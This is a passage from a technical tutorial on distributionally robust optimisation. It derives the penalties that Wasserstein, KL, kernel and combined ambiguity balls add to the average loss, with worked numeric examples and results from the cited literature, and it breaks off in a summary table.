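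In another example from the same paper, the input z lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the loss is t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t), with t = βz. This loss is convex but becomes infinitely steep as z approaches 0, so it has no global Lipschitz constant and the usual penalty is infinite. With β = 0.5 and the data at z = 0.5, the loss is −0.562 and L is about 1.12. The worst-case risk is −0.562 + 1.12r for radii r below 0.5 and 0 for radii of 0.5 or more.

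When examples differ in sensitivity, the adversary moves the most sensitive ones. Suppose half the data for the two-unit network lie at 0 and half at 1. With r = 0.05, the adversary can move the half at 1 by 0.1, which uses the whole radius and raises the risk by 0.5. This increase equals r times the larger of the two constants, 10, even though half the data are much less sensitive.

The smaller constant is harder to use in training because it depends on both the model and the sample, and finding it means searching the whole input space from each training example. Chu and colleagues leave an efficient method to future research.

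### A bound on the gap

Cranko and colleagues bound the gap using the convex envelope from the previous section, written co f for a loss f. On a graph, we can think of the envelope as a string pulled tight against the loss from below. Their bound is

gap ≤ r·Lip(f) − max{0, r·Lip(co f) − E[f − co f]}.

For a norm distance, the bound follows from the theorem for convex losses. The loss f is never below co f, so its worst-case risk is at least that of co f, which equals E[co f] + r·Lip(co f). It is also at least E[f], because P lies in the ball. Subtracting the larger of these two lower bounds from the penalised risk gives the formula. For a convex loss, co f = f, so the bound is 0.

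The bound is most useful when a small bump makes an otherwise convex loss steep. Let f(x) = |x| plus a triangular bump of height 0.05, which rises from x = 0.95 to x = 1 with slope 1 and falls to zero at x = 1.05. The bump doubles the Lipschitz constant of f to 2, but the envelope is |x|, whose constant is 1. With the data at 0 and r = 0.5, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The adversary's best plan moves half the mass to x = 1, where the loss is 1.05, so the worst-case risk is 0.525. The penalised risk is 1.0, so the true gap is 0.475, close to the bound.

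In other cases the bound is loose. The W-shaped loss of the previous section has no gap, because it rises at full slope far from the data. The loss is 0.4 at the origin, and its envelope is 0 within distance 2 of the origin. With the data at the origin and r = 0.5, the bound is 0.4 − max{0, 0.4 − 0.4} = 0.4.

For a bounded loss on R^d, the bound shows only that the worst-case risk is at least the expected loss. If a convex function rises between two points, it keeps rising at least as fast beyond them, so a convex function that is bounded above on the whole space is constant. The envelope of a bounded loss is therefore the constant inf f, which has Lipschitz constant 0. The maximum in the formula is then 0, and the bound becomes r·Lip(f), the entire penalty. This applies to the two-unit network, where the bound is 1.1 and the gap is 1.0, and to cross-entropy when the predicted probabilities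 stay between 0.01 and 0.99, since that loss cannot exceed log 100 ≈ 4.6.

Cranko and colleagues describe their bound as tight, in a limited sense. They show that if a set X0 contains a point where the loss is largest, then the largest gap over all distributions on X0 equals the bound with E[f − co f] replaced by the largest value of f − co f. The proof puts all the data at the point of maximum loss. No shift can then raise the risk, so the gap is the whole penalty, r·Lip(f). This does not show that the bound is close to the gap for any particular data set. Also, a non-negative loss that attains a maximum over the whole space is bounded, so its envelope is constant and the original bound is already r·Lip(f).

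The paper gives images in [0, 1]^d as an example of such a set X0. But the theorem allows the adversary to move data outside X0, and the bound can fail if the adversary must stay inside. For f(x) = x on [0, 1] with data at 0.9 and r = 0.3, the loss equals its envelope, so the formula gives 0, but the gap is 0.2.

### The cost of changing a label

In classification, the distance must also account for changes to an example's label. If changing a label adds infinite distance, the adversary can move only the features. The preprint by Cranko and colleagues extends the bound on the gap to this case by taking a separate convex envelope for each label. An infinite label distance also fixes the share of each label. If 10% of the clinic's old patients had the disease and 15% of the new ones do, the target lies outside the ball for every radius.

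Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, in their 2015 work on distributionally robust logistic regression, allow a finite cost. Let the distance be the norm of the change in the features, plus κ if the label changes. The dual then works much as before. For λ below ‖w‖∗ the inner supremum is infinite, and for larger λ it never pays to move the features. The adversary's only remaining choice is whether to flip the label. Flipping it turns the margin m = y w·x into −m and raises the logistic loss by

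log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = m.

Flipping therefore pays if m exceeds λκ, and

worst-case risk = R(P) + inf over λ ≥ ‖w‖∗ of { λr + E[max(0, m − λκ)] }.

If no example has a margin above κ‖w‖∗, the minimum is at λ = ‖w‖∗ and the penalty is again r‖w‖∗. Since m/‖w‖∗ is the distance from a correctly classified example to the decision boundary, this condition means that the transport cost of changing a label is at least that of moving any such example to the boundary.

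The example at (0.4, 0.2) has margin 2 and lies 0.4 from the boundary. With r = 0.1 and κ = 1, the worst-case risk is 0.627, the same as when κ is infinite. With κ = 0.2, the adversary can flip the label on half the mass, raising the loss by 2 per unit of mass flipped, and the worst-case risk rises to 0.127 + 1 = 1.127. This adversary first targets the examples that the model classifies most confidently, because a wrong label raises their loss the most.

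The ordinary Lipschitz penalty is infinite for any finite κ, because flipping a label changes the loss by |w·x| over a distance of κ, and |w·x| has no upper limit when the features can lie anywhere. The worst-case risk is still finite. The constant that Chu and colleagues measure from the training examples is also finite, because it uses only margins that occur in the sample. For the single example with κ = 0.2, this constant is 2/0.2 = 10, and the resulting bound, 0.127 + 0.1 × 10, is exact.

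### Nonlinear classifiers and the two labels

Huang and colleagues extend their exact reductions to classification and report that they hold for fewer losses than in their general setting, though still well beyond linear classifiers. One source of the restriction appears even with fixed labels and the average loss. Suppose a classifier predicts the positive class when its score f(x) is above 0, and its loss is a decreasing function of the margin y f(x). To raise the loss without limit, the adversary needs a direction in which the score keeps rising for negative examples and one in which it keeps falling for positive examples. Equality for every P requires both directions, each at full slope, because P may contain only one of the labels.

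A linear score rises without limit in one direction and falls without limit in the opposite one. The score f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1, which is positive outside a unit ball, also rises without limit but never falls below −1. Suppose the loss is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)) and every training example is positive and lies at distance 3 from the centre, where its loss is 0. The most harmful move is to the centre, where the loss is 2. The adversary gains 2 over a distance of 3, so with r = 0.3 the worst-case risk is 0.2, while the penalised risk is 0.3. If just one example in a thousand is negative, the adversary can move that example ever further out, where its loss rises with slope 1, and the two risks become equal. Whether equality holds for this classifier can therefore depend on a single training label.

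### Zero–one error

The zero–one loss is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. It jumps at the decision boundary, and two points on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close, so the ratio of change in loss to distance is unbounded and the loss has no Lipschitz constant.

The worst-case error is still well defined. Let D be the distance from an example to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong for that label, with D = 0 if the example is already misclassified. Le, Dao and colleagues, in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2023) with reducing the worst case to a fractional knapsack problem, in which the adversary moves the examples with the smallest D first until it has used up the radius r. Suppose ten equally weighted examples have D = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The ordinary error is 0.1. With r = 0.06, the adversary can push the next three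 examples over the boundary, which uses 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 of the radius and raises the error to 0.4.

No fixed multiple of r bounds this rise for every data set. If D is spread evenly between 0 and 1, pushing every example with D ≤ t over the boundary requires a radius of t²/2 and adds t to the error, so a radius r raises the error by √(2r). A radius of 0.005 adds 0.1, and a radius a hundred times smaller still adds 0.01. Le and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Yang and Gao that relates the regularising effect of zero–one DRO to the radius and the density of the data near the boundary.

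A surrogate loss replaces the jump with a slope. One example is the ramp loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin γ, and is 0 beyond that. It is never below the zero–one loss. If the score has Lipschitz constant K, the ramp loss has constant at most K/γ, so

worst-case error ≤ E[ramp loss of width γ] + rK/γ

for every γ > 0. For a linear classifier, minimising the right-hand side over γ gives exactly the worst-case error. To see this, consider the dual for the zero–one loss, which is the minimum over λ of λr + E[max(0, 1 − λD)]. Here D is the positive part of the margin divided by ‖w‖∗, so setting λ = ‖w‖∗/γ turns the expectation into the average ramp loss. Le and colleagues note that Ho-Nguyen and Wright obtained a reformulation with a regularised ramp loss for training linear classifiers.

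In the example with weights (3, 4), the margin is 2 and D = 0.4, so a radius of 0.1 can move a quarter of the mass over the boundary. A ramp of width 2 gives this exact value, 0 + 0.1 × 5/2 = 0.25, while a ramp of width 1 gives 0.5. The usual convex surrogates are looser. The logistic loss is 0.693 at the boundary, so we must divide it by 0.693 to make it an upper bound on the zero–one loss, and the bound becomes 0.627/0.693 ≈ 0.90. However, training a linear classifier is a convex problem with these surrogates but not with the ramp loss.

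For a network, D is at least m/K when the margin m is positive, but it may be much larger, and then the bound is loose. The two agree at every point only if the score can change at its full slope K from every point over every distance. A result by Huang and colleagues shows how strict such a condition is. They consider Value-at-Risk, the threshold that the loss exceeds with a given probability. They ask when one can compute its worst case by treating the loss values as one-dimensional data and letting them move within a Wasserstein ball of radius proportional to r. This works for every P and every r if and only if

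sup over ‖y‖ ≤ ε of f(x + y) − f(x) = Lip(f)·ε for every x and every ε > 0.

The condition is necessary even if we require the reduction only for Value-at-Risk at a single level below 1. The growth condition for the average loss only constrains the loss far away. Logistic loss meets the growth condition but fails the stricter one, because it is nearly flat where the margin is large.

If we apply this result to the score for negative examples and to the negated score for positive examples, the score must be able to both rise and fall at full slope from every point. Huang and colleagues prove that only linear functions can do this under Euclidean distance. Nonlinear functions can do it under some other distances. For example, if distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs, the score x1 + sin(x2) qualifies, because changing x1 alone raises or lowers it by exactly the distance moved.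 Under Euclidean distance, the same score has Lipschitz constant √2 but an average slope of at most 1 over long distances, so it fails even the growth condition.

### Equal values, equal minimisers and upper bounds

DRO and Lipschitz-penalised training can produce the same model even if the two risks differ. Suppose the losses are cx on [0, 1] with c at least 1, the data are at 0.9, and r = 0.3. The worst-case risk is then c and the penalised risk is 1.2c, and both are smallest at c = 1.

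If the gap between penalised and worst-case risk differs between models, minimising one can select a different model from minimising the other. Suppose r = 0.11, the data are at 0, and the candidates are the two-unit network and a model whose loss is 0.5 everywhere. The network has the lower worst-case risk (0.1 against 0.5) but the higher penalised risk (1.1 against 0.5). Penalised training therefore selects the constant-loss model, whose worst-case risk is five times as high.

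The resulting loss of robustness is at most the gap at the DRO solution. Let A be that solution and B the model obtained by penalised training. The worst-case risk of B is at most its penalised risk, which is at most the penalised risk of A because B minimises penalised risk. The penalised risk of A equals its worst-case risk plus its gap, so the worst-case risk of B exceeds that of A by at most this gap. The gaps of other models do not affect this bound.

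Even exact DRO with a surrogate loss may rank models differently from worst-case zero–one error. Le and colleagues prove that, when labels are fixed, the two rankings agree for all measurable scoring functions, samples and radii only if the surrogate is a positive multiple of the zero–one loss plus a constant for each label. This excludes cross-entropy, hinge and logistic loss. They also show that for cross-entropy at any positive radius, a model whose worst-case error is close to 1 can have a lower worst-case loss than a model that is never wrong.

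For example, suppose every example has label 1. Model A scores label 1 higher than the other label by 0.01 at every input, so it is always right and its cross-entropy is always 0.688. Model B gives both labels the same score near 99% of the data, which counts as an error and gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. Near the remaining 1%, which lies 100 units away, it gives label 1 a probability close to 1. With r = 0.1, the adversary can move only a tenth of that 1% into the region where the scores are tied. Model B therefore has a worst-case error of 0.991, but its worst-case cross-entropy is only 0.687, slightly below model A's.

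Such functions are contrived, but Le and colleagues also report pairs of trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers in which the one with the lower worst-case cross-entropy has the higher worst-case classification error. The evidence for these pairs comes from attacks, which give lower bounds on the worst-case risks.

An upper bound can be enough to judge a single model. R(P) + r·Lip(ℓ) bounds the worst-case risk in every example above where the loss has a finite Lipschitz constant. For logistic regression with a finite label cost, the constant measured from the data replaces Lip(ℓ), and zero–one error requires a surrogate loss. Such a bound is useful only if it is below the loss's maximum. The bounds of 1.2 for f(x) = x on [0, 1] and 1.1 for the two-unit network are valid but not useful, because neither loss can exceed 1.

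## Other ways to draw the ball and the penalties they give

A W1 ball limits only the average distance that the data move, so the adversary can use the whole radius to move just a few examples. Other balls restrict the adversary differently and so give different penalties. The penalty may be an average slope instead of the steepest one, or a measure of how widely the losses spread. Many of these penalties match the worst-case risk only approximately, when the radius is small.

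### Wasserstein balls with p above 1

In a Wp ball of radius r with p > 1, long moves use up a disproportionate amount of the adversary's budget. If the adversary moves only a share s of the mass, it can move that share a distance of r/s^(1/p). A loss with Lipschitz constant L then rises on average by at most L·r·s^(1−1/p), which tends to 0 as s does, so the adversary no longer gains by creating a few extreme outliers.

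In the earlier logistic example, with a single data point and r = 0.1, a W1 adversary could move 1% of the mass 10 units and raise the average loss by 0.48. A W2 adversary can move that 1% only 1 unit, which adds 0.029. Moving all the mass 0.1 units adds more, 0.074. No other plan in the W2 ball exceeds this, because in this example the gain from a move is a concave function of the squared distance.

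For a small radius we can find the penalty with a linear approximation. Define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a coupling (Z, Z′) of P with a distribution in the ball,

R(Q) − R(P) ≈ E[∇ℓ(Z)·(Z′ − Z)]

≤ E[‖∇ℓ(Z)‖∗ · ‖Z′ − Z‖]

≤ r · (E‖∇ℓ(Z)‖∗^q)^(1/q).

The last step applies Hölder's inequality. The adversary reaches equality by moving each example in its direction of steepest ascent, by a distance proportional to ‖∇ℓ(Z)‖∗^(q−1). The worst-case risk is therefore R(P) + r·(E‖∇ℓ‖∗^q)^(1/q), plus terms that shrink faster than r. The penalty is the root-mean-square slope for p = 2 and the average slope for p = ∞. As p falls towards 1, it approaches the steepest slope among the data points.

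The two-unit network from the previous section shows how much this matters. Its loss rises from 0 to 1 between x = 1 and x = 1.1 and is flat elsewhere. Suppose the data are now uniform between 0 and 2, so that 5% of them lie on the slope, and r = 0.01.

| Ball | Slope in the penalty | Penalty | True rise in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | average, 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| W2 | root mean square, 2.24 | 0.0224 | 0.0219 |
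| W1 | steepest, 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0750 |

The W1 adversary raises the expected loss by less than the penalty because too few examples lie on the slope. Moving all of them to the top uses a quarter of the radius, and after that the adversary has to move examples that start where the loss is flat.

This loss is neither convex nor smooth, but the approximation still works. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) proves it for differentiable losses whose gradient grows no faster than |z|^(p−1). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt) extends the result to losses with kinks and applies it to a two-layer leaky ReLU network with cross-entropy loss. The extension requires bounded inputs and a data distribution that puts little mass near the kinks. An example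 within about r of a kink contributes an error of order r, so if only a share of order r lies that close, the total error is of order r². The gradient penalty therefore applies to networks for which the W1 equality fails.

For smooth losses, they also show that the remainder is of order r² if p is at least 2, and of order r^p if p is between 1 and 2. They give an example where the second rate cannot be improved, in which the loss is z^p on the non-negative half-line and all the data are at 0. The gradient at 0 is 0, but the adversary still raises the risk by r^p.

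For W1, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt obtain only a two-sided bound. The rise in risk is at most r times the steepest average slope from a data point to any other point, and at least a fraction η of that bound, minus a small remainder. The lower bound holds, for example, if the loss does not curve downwards too sharply and a fixed share of the data has a local slope of at least η times the Lipschitz constant. Minimising the worst-case risk then still controls the steepest slope, but more loosely.

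### What a first-order penalty leaves out

A first-order penalty is an approximation, so it can be smaller than the true rise in risk. In the logistic example, the loss has slope 0.596. With r = 0.1, the W2 penalty is 0.060 and the true rise is 0.074. With r = 0.01, they are 0.00596 and 0.00609. At the larger radius, the Lipschitz penalty is 0.5, which is far larger than the true rise, but unlike the W2 penalty it is a guaranteed upper bound.

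Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives the next term. For an expected loss on the line and a W2 ball it is

(r²/2) · E[ℓ″(Z)·ℓ′(Z)²] / E[ℓ′(Z)²],

the average curvature, with more weight on steep examples. In the logistic example this adds 0.013 and brings the estimate to 0.073. The theorem assumes that P puts no positive mass on any single point, which excludes a training sample, and its simplest sufficient condition is a strongly concave loss. The logistic example meets neither requirement, so the agreement there comes from direct calculation and not from the theorem.

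The gradient penalty also depends only on slopes at the data. Bartl and colleagues propose it as a measure of a network's robustness that doesn't depend on the architecture or on a particular attack. But if a smooth, non-negative loss is 0 at an example, its gradient there is also 0, however steep the loss is nearby. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly can therefore have a tiny gradient penalty on those data without being robust at any radius of practical interest. Computing the penalty on held-out examples would give a less misleading measure of robustness.

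Bartl and colleagues also prove that, to first order in r, DRO does not improve on the worst-case risk of the best ERM solution. Because the average loss is flat in the weights at an ERM solution, changing the weights by order r raises it by only order r². The same change lowers the penalty by order r², so the worst-case risk can improve only at second order. The choice of model matters at first order only when several tie for the lowest average loss, and DRO then selects the one with the smallest gradient norm.

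### Two losses with exact penalties

For squared error in a linear regression the W2 worst case has a closed form. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, hold the responses y fixed, let the adversary move the inputs x, and show that minimising the worst-case risk is the same as minimising

(√MSE + r‖w‖∗)²,

where MSE is the mean squared error on the training sample. (They write the ball's size as δ = r².)

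Moving an input by Δ changes the residual e = y − w·x by an amount d, where |d| ≤ ‖w‖∗‖Δ‖. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, √E[(e + d)²] is at most √E[e²] + √E[d²], which is at most √MSE + r‖w‖∗. The adversary reaches this bound by moving each input a distance proportional to the size of its residual, in the direction that most increases it.

If two examples have residuals of 1 and 3, the MSE is 5. With w = (3, 4), r = 0.1 and distance measured as the largest change in either input, ‖w‖∗ = 7 and the worst-case risk is (2.236 + 0.7)² = 8.62. The increase is 3.62, of which 3.13 is the gradient penalty and 0.49 is r²‖w‖∗². Over a W1 ball the worst-case risk would be infinite, because squared error has no Lipschitz constant.

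Squaring does not change which w is best, so the DRO solution minimises √MSE + r‖w‖∗. With the largest-change distance, this is the square-root lasso, an established method for regression with many inputs. Chu and colleagues obtain the same form for other finite p when the loss is the p-th power of a non-negative function whose steepest rise is attainable from the data.

With the absolute error |y − w·x|, the choice of p makes no difference. From any example, the adversary can raise the loss at the full rate ‖w‖∗ over any distance, so moving every example by r raises the risk by r‖w‖∗. The resulting distribution lies in every Wp ball of radius r, and no distribution in the W1 ball raises the risk more. The same holds for any loss that can rise at its full slope from every point, which is the strict condition of the previous section. Huang and colleagues prove that the convex losses with this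 property are exactly the maxima of linear functions whose slopes all have the same dual norm.

### W∞ balls and adversarial training

In a W∞ ball no example moves further than r, so with fixed labels the adversary can treat each example separately, and the worst-case risk is

E[ sup over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(x + δ, y) ].

This is the objective of adversarial training, which perturbs each training image within a small distance so as to raise the loss and then fits the model to the perturbed images. Since the W∞ ball lies inside the W1 ball,

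adversarial risk ≤ W1 worst-case risk ≤ R(P) + r·Lip(ℓ).

For the two-unit network, the three values are 0.480, 0.550 and 0.575. For the single logistic example at r = 0.1, they are 0.201, 0.627 and 0.627. A Lipschitz penalty therefore protects against adversarial perturbations, but it may be much larger than the increase in loss they can cause.

Cranko and colleagues add an adversary to this chain that gives each example its own limit g(z), where only the average limit must be at most r. Its worst-case risk lies between the adversarial risk and the W1 worst-case risk. It equals the W1 risk if the loss is continuous on a compact set that carries P and P has no atoms (points of positive probability). Equality can fail for a training sample, which consists entirely of atoms, although they suggest in their preprint that training samples also qualify because a finite set is compact. In the logistic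 example, the adversary with individual limits can move the single example only 0.1 units, which gives a risk of 0.201, while the W1 adversary can split the example's mass and approach a risk of 0.627.

To test how loose the whole chain is, Cranko and colleagues drew 100 random classifiers, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on images of handwritten digits. They estimated the adversarial risk with a gradient-based attack and plotted it against the Lipschitz-penalised risk. The points lay close to the diagonal. Attacks can only underestimate the adversarial risk, which makes the chain look looser than it is, so the attack's error can't explain the close match. However, random sums of wide bumps are much smoother than a trained deep network.

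The W∞ ball suits a camera that changes every image slightly, but it excludes rare changes larger than its radius. If one image in a thousand moves by 1 unit and the others don't move, the W1 distance is 0.001 but the W∞ distance is 1.

### KL balls and the spread of the losses

An adversary confined to a KL ball changes the probabilities of outcomes instead of moving them. Let ρ be the radius. For any β > 0, define ψ(β) = log E[e^(βℓ(Z))], and let Q_β be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome z by e^(βℓ(z) − ψ(β)). Substituting this weight into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for every Q,

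KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q_β) + β·R(Q) − ψ(β).

A KL divergence is never negative, so

R(Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ψ(β)) / β,

with equality for Q = Q_β. If we choose β so that KL(Q_β‖P) = ρ, then Q_β is the worst distribution in the ball. The adversary raises the weight of each outcome exponentially in its loss.

For small β, the risk of Q_β exceeds R(P) by about β·Var(ℓ), and its divergence from P is about β²·Var(ℓ)/2. Setting the divergence equal to ρ gives β ≈ √(2ρ/Var(ℓ)), and therefore

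worst-case risk ≈ R(P) + √(2ρ·Var(ℓ)).

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) proves this for losses that vary under P and for which e^(βℓ) has a finite average when β is near 0. It also gives the next term, ρ·κ₃/(3·Var(ℓ)), where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of the loss from its mean. A long tail of high losses therefore makes the worst case higher than the variance alone indicates.

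Suppose the logistic regression with weights (3, 4) has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of patients and 2.1 on the other 10%. The average loss is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.6. With ρ = 0.02, the penalty is √(0.04 × 0.36) = 0.12, and the next term adds 0.011, for a total of 0.431. The exact worst case raises the share of patients with the higher loss from 10% to 16.5%, for an average loss of 0.430.

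*Worst-case sensitivity* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2020) derives penalties for several other balls that reweight a finite set of outcomes. Any smooth f-divergence again gives a multiple of the standard deviation. A total-variation ball of radius r lets the adversary move probability r from the lowest loss to the highest, so its penalty is r times the range of the losses. A ball that caps each outcome's probability at 1 + ε times its original value gives a penalty of ε times the difference between the average loss and the lowest loss.

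Gotoh and colleagues point out that a model trained with that last penalty can be less robust than the ERM model when both are judged by a smooth f-divergence. The penalty discourages a spread of unusually good outcomes without shortening the tail of bad ones. They also find that the W1 ball has no effect in the inventory problem. Prices fix the rate at which cost changes with demand, so the W1 penalty is the same for every order quantity and the ERM choice stays the same.

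A penalty on the standard deviation is usually non-convex in the model's weights, even when the loss is convex. The worst-case risk over the KL ball is convex in that case, because it is a supremum of weighted averages of convex functions. A 2019 paper by Duchi and Namkoong therefore uses f-divergence balls as a convex substitute for variance penalties. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies the expansion to Bayesian models, with one ball around the distribution of the unknown parameter and another around that of the outcomes given the parameter, and obtains a penalty for each source of uncertainty.

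### A new camera and a growing subgroup

A KL ball around a training sample contains only reweightings of the training examples, so it cannot include the distribution from a camera that produces new images. Bartl and colleagues add that a modeller can avoid this limitation only by making structural assumptions, which the data may not support. By contrast, a W1 ball of radius 0.5 includes the distribution from a camera that shifts every training image by 0.5 units.

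Suppose the camera stays the same and a subgroup grows from 1% of patients to 10%. The KL divergence is 0.1·log 10 + 0.9·log(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.144. If the subgroup's images lie 50 units from all the others, the W1 distance is 0.09 × 50 = 4.5, nine times the distance for the new camera. If the model's loss is 2.0 on the subgroup and 0.2 elsewhere, the shift raises the average loss by 0.09 × 1.8 = 0.162. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the W1 inequality bounds the rise by 4.5, which is too loose to be useful. The largest rise over the KL ball of radius 0.144 is exactly 0.162, because the loss takes only two values and the worst case is therefore reached by enlarging the subgroup.

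But the variance penalty at a radius of 0.144 is only 0.096, which understates the harm because that radius is not small for a group this rare. Protecting a rare subgroup would require the exact worst case, or at least the next term in Lam's expansion.

### When reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

In classification, an f-divergence ball may have no effect on the decisions at all. Hu, Niu, Sato and Sugiyama drew attention to this in 2018. With the zero–one loss, the adversary's best plan is to move probability from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. For a KL ball, the worst-case error of a model with ordinary error e is the largest s for which

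s·log(s/e) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − e)) ≤ ρ.

The worst-case error s rises with the ordinary error e until s reaches 1. Models with the same ordinary error therefore have the same worst-case error, and ranking models by one ranks them by the other. The radius affects the reported error but not the choice of model.

DRO with a surrogate loss gives the same decisions as ERM under stronger conditions: the loss is a convex, decreasing function of the margin, such as logistic loss, and the score can be any function of x. The DRO solution then minimises the risk under its own worst-case weights. If it predicted the negative label at an image where the positive label is more likely, its loss there would be higher for the positive label, so the adversary would have made that label even more likely. Predicting the positive label would then give a lower risk under these weights, which is a contradiction.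 The DRO solution therefore always predicts the more likely label, as does ERM with the same loss and an unrestricted score.

The argument fails if the score must have a particular form. A linear classifier, for example, cannot choose each prediction separately, so reweighting can improve its predictions for one group and worsen them for another. The argument also fails if the adversary must reweight whole groups of patients instead of single examples. The conclusion partly holds in practice for a flexible network, because if the loss is nearly 0 on every training example, it stays nearly 0 under any moderate reweighting of them.

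### Transport inequalities: from a KL ball to a Lipschitz penalty

For some distributions P, a KL ball does fit inside a W1 ball. P satisfies a transport inequality with constant C if

W1(Q, P) ≤ √(2C·KL(Q‖P)) for every Q.

The W1 inequality then shows that, over a KL ball of radius ρ, the risk rises by at most Lip(ℓ)·√(2Cρ).

One way to establish a transport inequality is to show that Lipschitz functions have light tails under P, in the sense that

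log E[e^(β(g(Z) − E g(Z)))] ≤ Cβ²/2

for every β and every function g with Lipschitz constant 1. Put g in place of the loss in the earlier bound on R(Q). For any Q with KL(Q‖P) = ρ, the average of g rises by at most ρ/β + Cβ/2. The best choice, β = √(2ρ/C), gives √(2Cρ). By Kantorovich and Rubinstein's theorem, W1 is the largest such rise over all g, so the transport inequality follows.

Comparing the bound with the variance penalty as ρ tends to 0 shows that Var(ℓ) ≤ C·Lip(ℓ)². The Lipschitz penalty is therefore never smaller than the variance penalty, and it is much larger if the loss is steep only in regions that have low probability under P.

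The Lipschitz bound and the variance penalty agree if P is Gaussian and the loss is linear. Let P have standard deviation σ in every direction, so that C = σ² under Euclidean distance, and let ℓ(z) = w·z. Then Q_β is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by βσ²w. Its divergence from P is β²σ²‖w‖²/2, so at radius ρ the risk rises by exactly σ‖w‖√(2ρ), which is the value of both the bound and the penalty. With w = (3, 4), σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.02, the mean moves 0.04 units and the risk rises by 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. The adversary can shift the whole distribution just by reweighting outcomes because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere, whereas a training sample contains only the observed points.

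For images, C can be too large for the inequality to be useful. If no two outcomes are more than D apart, W1 is at most D times the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by √(KL/2). Every such P therefore satisfies a transport inequality with C = D²/4. For the 150,528-pixel images of the first section, D is 388, so a KL radius of 0.02 corresponds to a W1 radius of 38.8. The crude brightness change in that section covers the same W1 distance, yet an adversary in this KL ball could only raise a subgroup's share from 10% to 16.5%. Real image distributions may have a better constant, but that would need to be proved. The inequality also works in only one direction, since a small W1 distance does not limit the KL divergence.

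### Kernel distances

W1 belongs to a family of distances called integral probability metrics. Each is defined by a class of test functions and equals the largest difference between any one function's averages under P and Q. For W1, the test functions are those with Lipschitz constant at most 1. If the loss is c times a test function, its average can rise by at most c·r within a ball of radius r. Husain (2020) derives the corresponding penalties for the whole family.

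A kernel distance takes its test functions from a class defined by a similarity measure k(z, z′). The class contains weighted sums of bumps, g(z) = Σ aᵢk(zᵢ, z), and their limits, and ‖g‖² is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs. The test functions are those with norm at most 1, so the penalty on a loss ℓ in this class is r‖ℓ‖. Staib and Jegelka showed in 2019 that kernel DRO is roughly equivalent to penalising this norm. The equivalence is not exact in general, because the change to P that would raise the loss fastest may require negative probabilities.

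Under a Gaussian kernel, the distance between two points is at most √2, however far apart they are in the input space. Moving a share s of the data any distance therefore shifts the distribution by at most s√2 in kernel distance. Such a ball resembles a total-variation ball for large moves and a Wasserstein ball for small ones. Any loss with a finite kernel norm is bounded, so distant outliers can raise the risk only by a limited amount. But the ordinary logistic loss of a linear classifier is unbounded, so it has no finite norm, and its worst-case risk over this ball is infinite.

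### Transport and reweighting together

A hospital that buys a new camera may also start to see different patients. To cover both changes, one can let the adversary reweight the data first and then move them. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study balls in which the distance from P to Q is the lowest value of

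D(η‖P) + C(η, Q)

over all intermediate distributions η, where D is an f-divergence and C is a transport cost. With the KL divergence, the worst-case risk over a ball of radius r is

inf over λ > 0 of { λr + λ·log E[exp(ℓ_λ(Z)/λ)] }, where ℓ_λ(Z) = sup_z ( ℓ(z) − λ·c(Z, z) )

and c is the cost of moving a single example. The supremum produces an adversarial example, and the exponential then gives the most harmful ones extra weight.

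For a convex loss on R^d with a norm as the moving cost, the supremum is the one already solved for the W1 ball, so the formula reduces to the KL problem with the restriction λ ≥ Lip(ℓ). Reweighting raises the risk in proportion to √r and transport only in proportion to r, so at a very small radius the restriction has no effect and the adversary only reweights. At larger radii it uses both. In the example with losses 0.1 and 2.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 5, the worst-case risk at radius 0.02 is 0.400 with transport alone, 0.430 with reweighting alone and 0.440 with both.

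Birrell and Shen allow moving costs that are 0 within a distance δ and grow beyond it. A perturbed image can then lie outside the usual adversarial-training ball if it raises the loss enough to outweigh the moving cost. They cite earlier experiments in which such soft limits and the added reweighting improved adversarial robustness.

Their own results compare the lowest worst-case risk on n training examples with the lowest worst-case risk under the true source distribution, for a fixed radius. With transport alone, the difference in either direction exceeds 2Dₙ + ε with probability at most exp(−2ε²n/B²), where B bounds the loss and Dₙ measures the complexity of the set of models. For B = 5, n = 50,000 and ε = 0.05, this probability is about 0.00005. The complexity term may well be the larger problem for a deep network. With reweighting added, the theorem covers only classification and has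 further terms that depend on how common each class is, because a class with few examples is an unreliable target for the adversary. The authors describe it as the first guarantee of this kind for the combined balls. It assumes a loss that is Lipschitz in the input, and it bounds the gap between sample and source but doesn't establish whether the target lies in the ball.

### The balls and their penalties

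In the table, L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and "first-order" means that the error vanishes faster than the penalty as the radius shrinks.

| Ball | Penalty added to the average loss | Relation to the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| W1, convex loss on R^d or growth condition | r·L | exact |
| W1, any other Lipschitz loss | r·L | upper bound |
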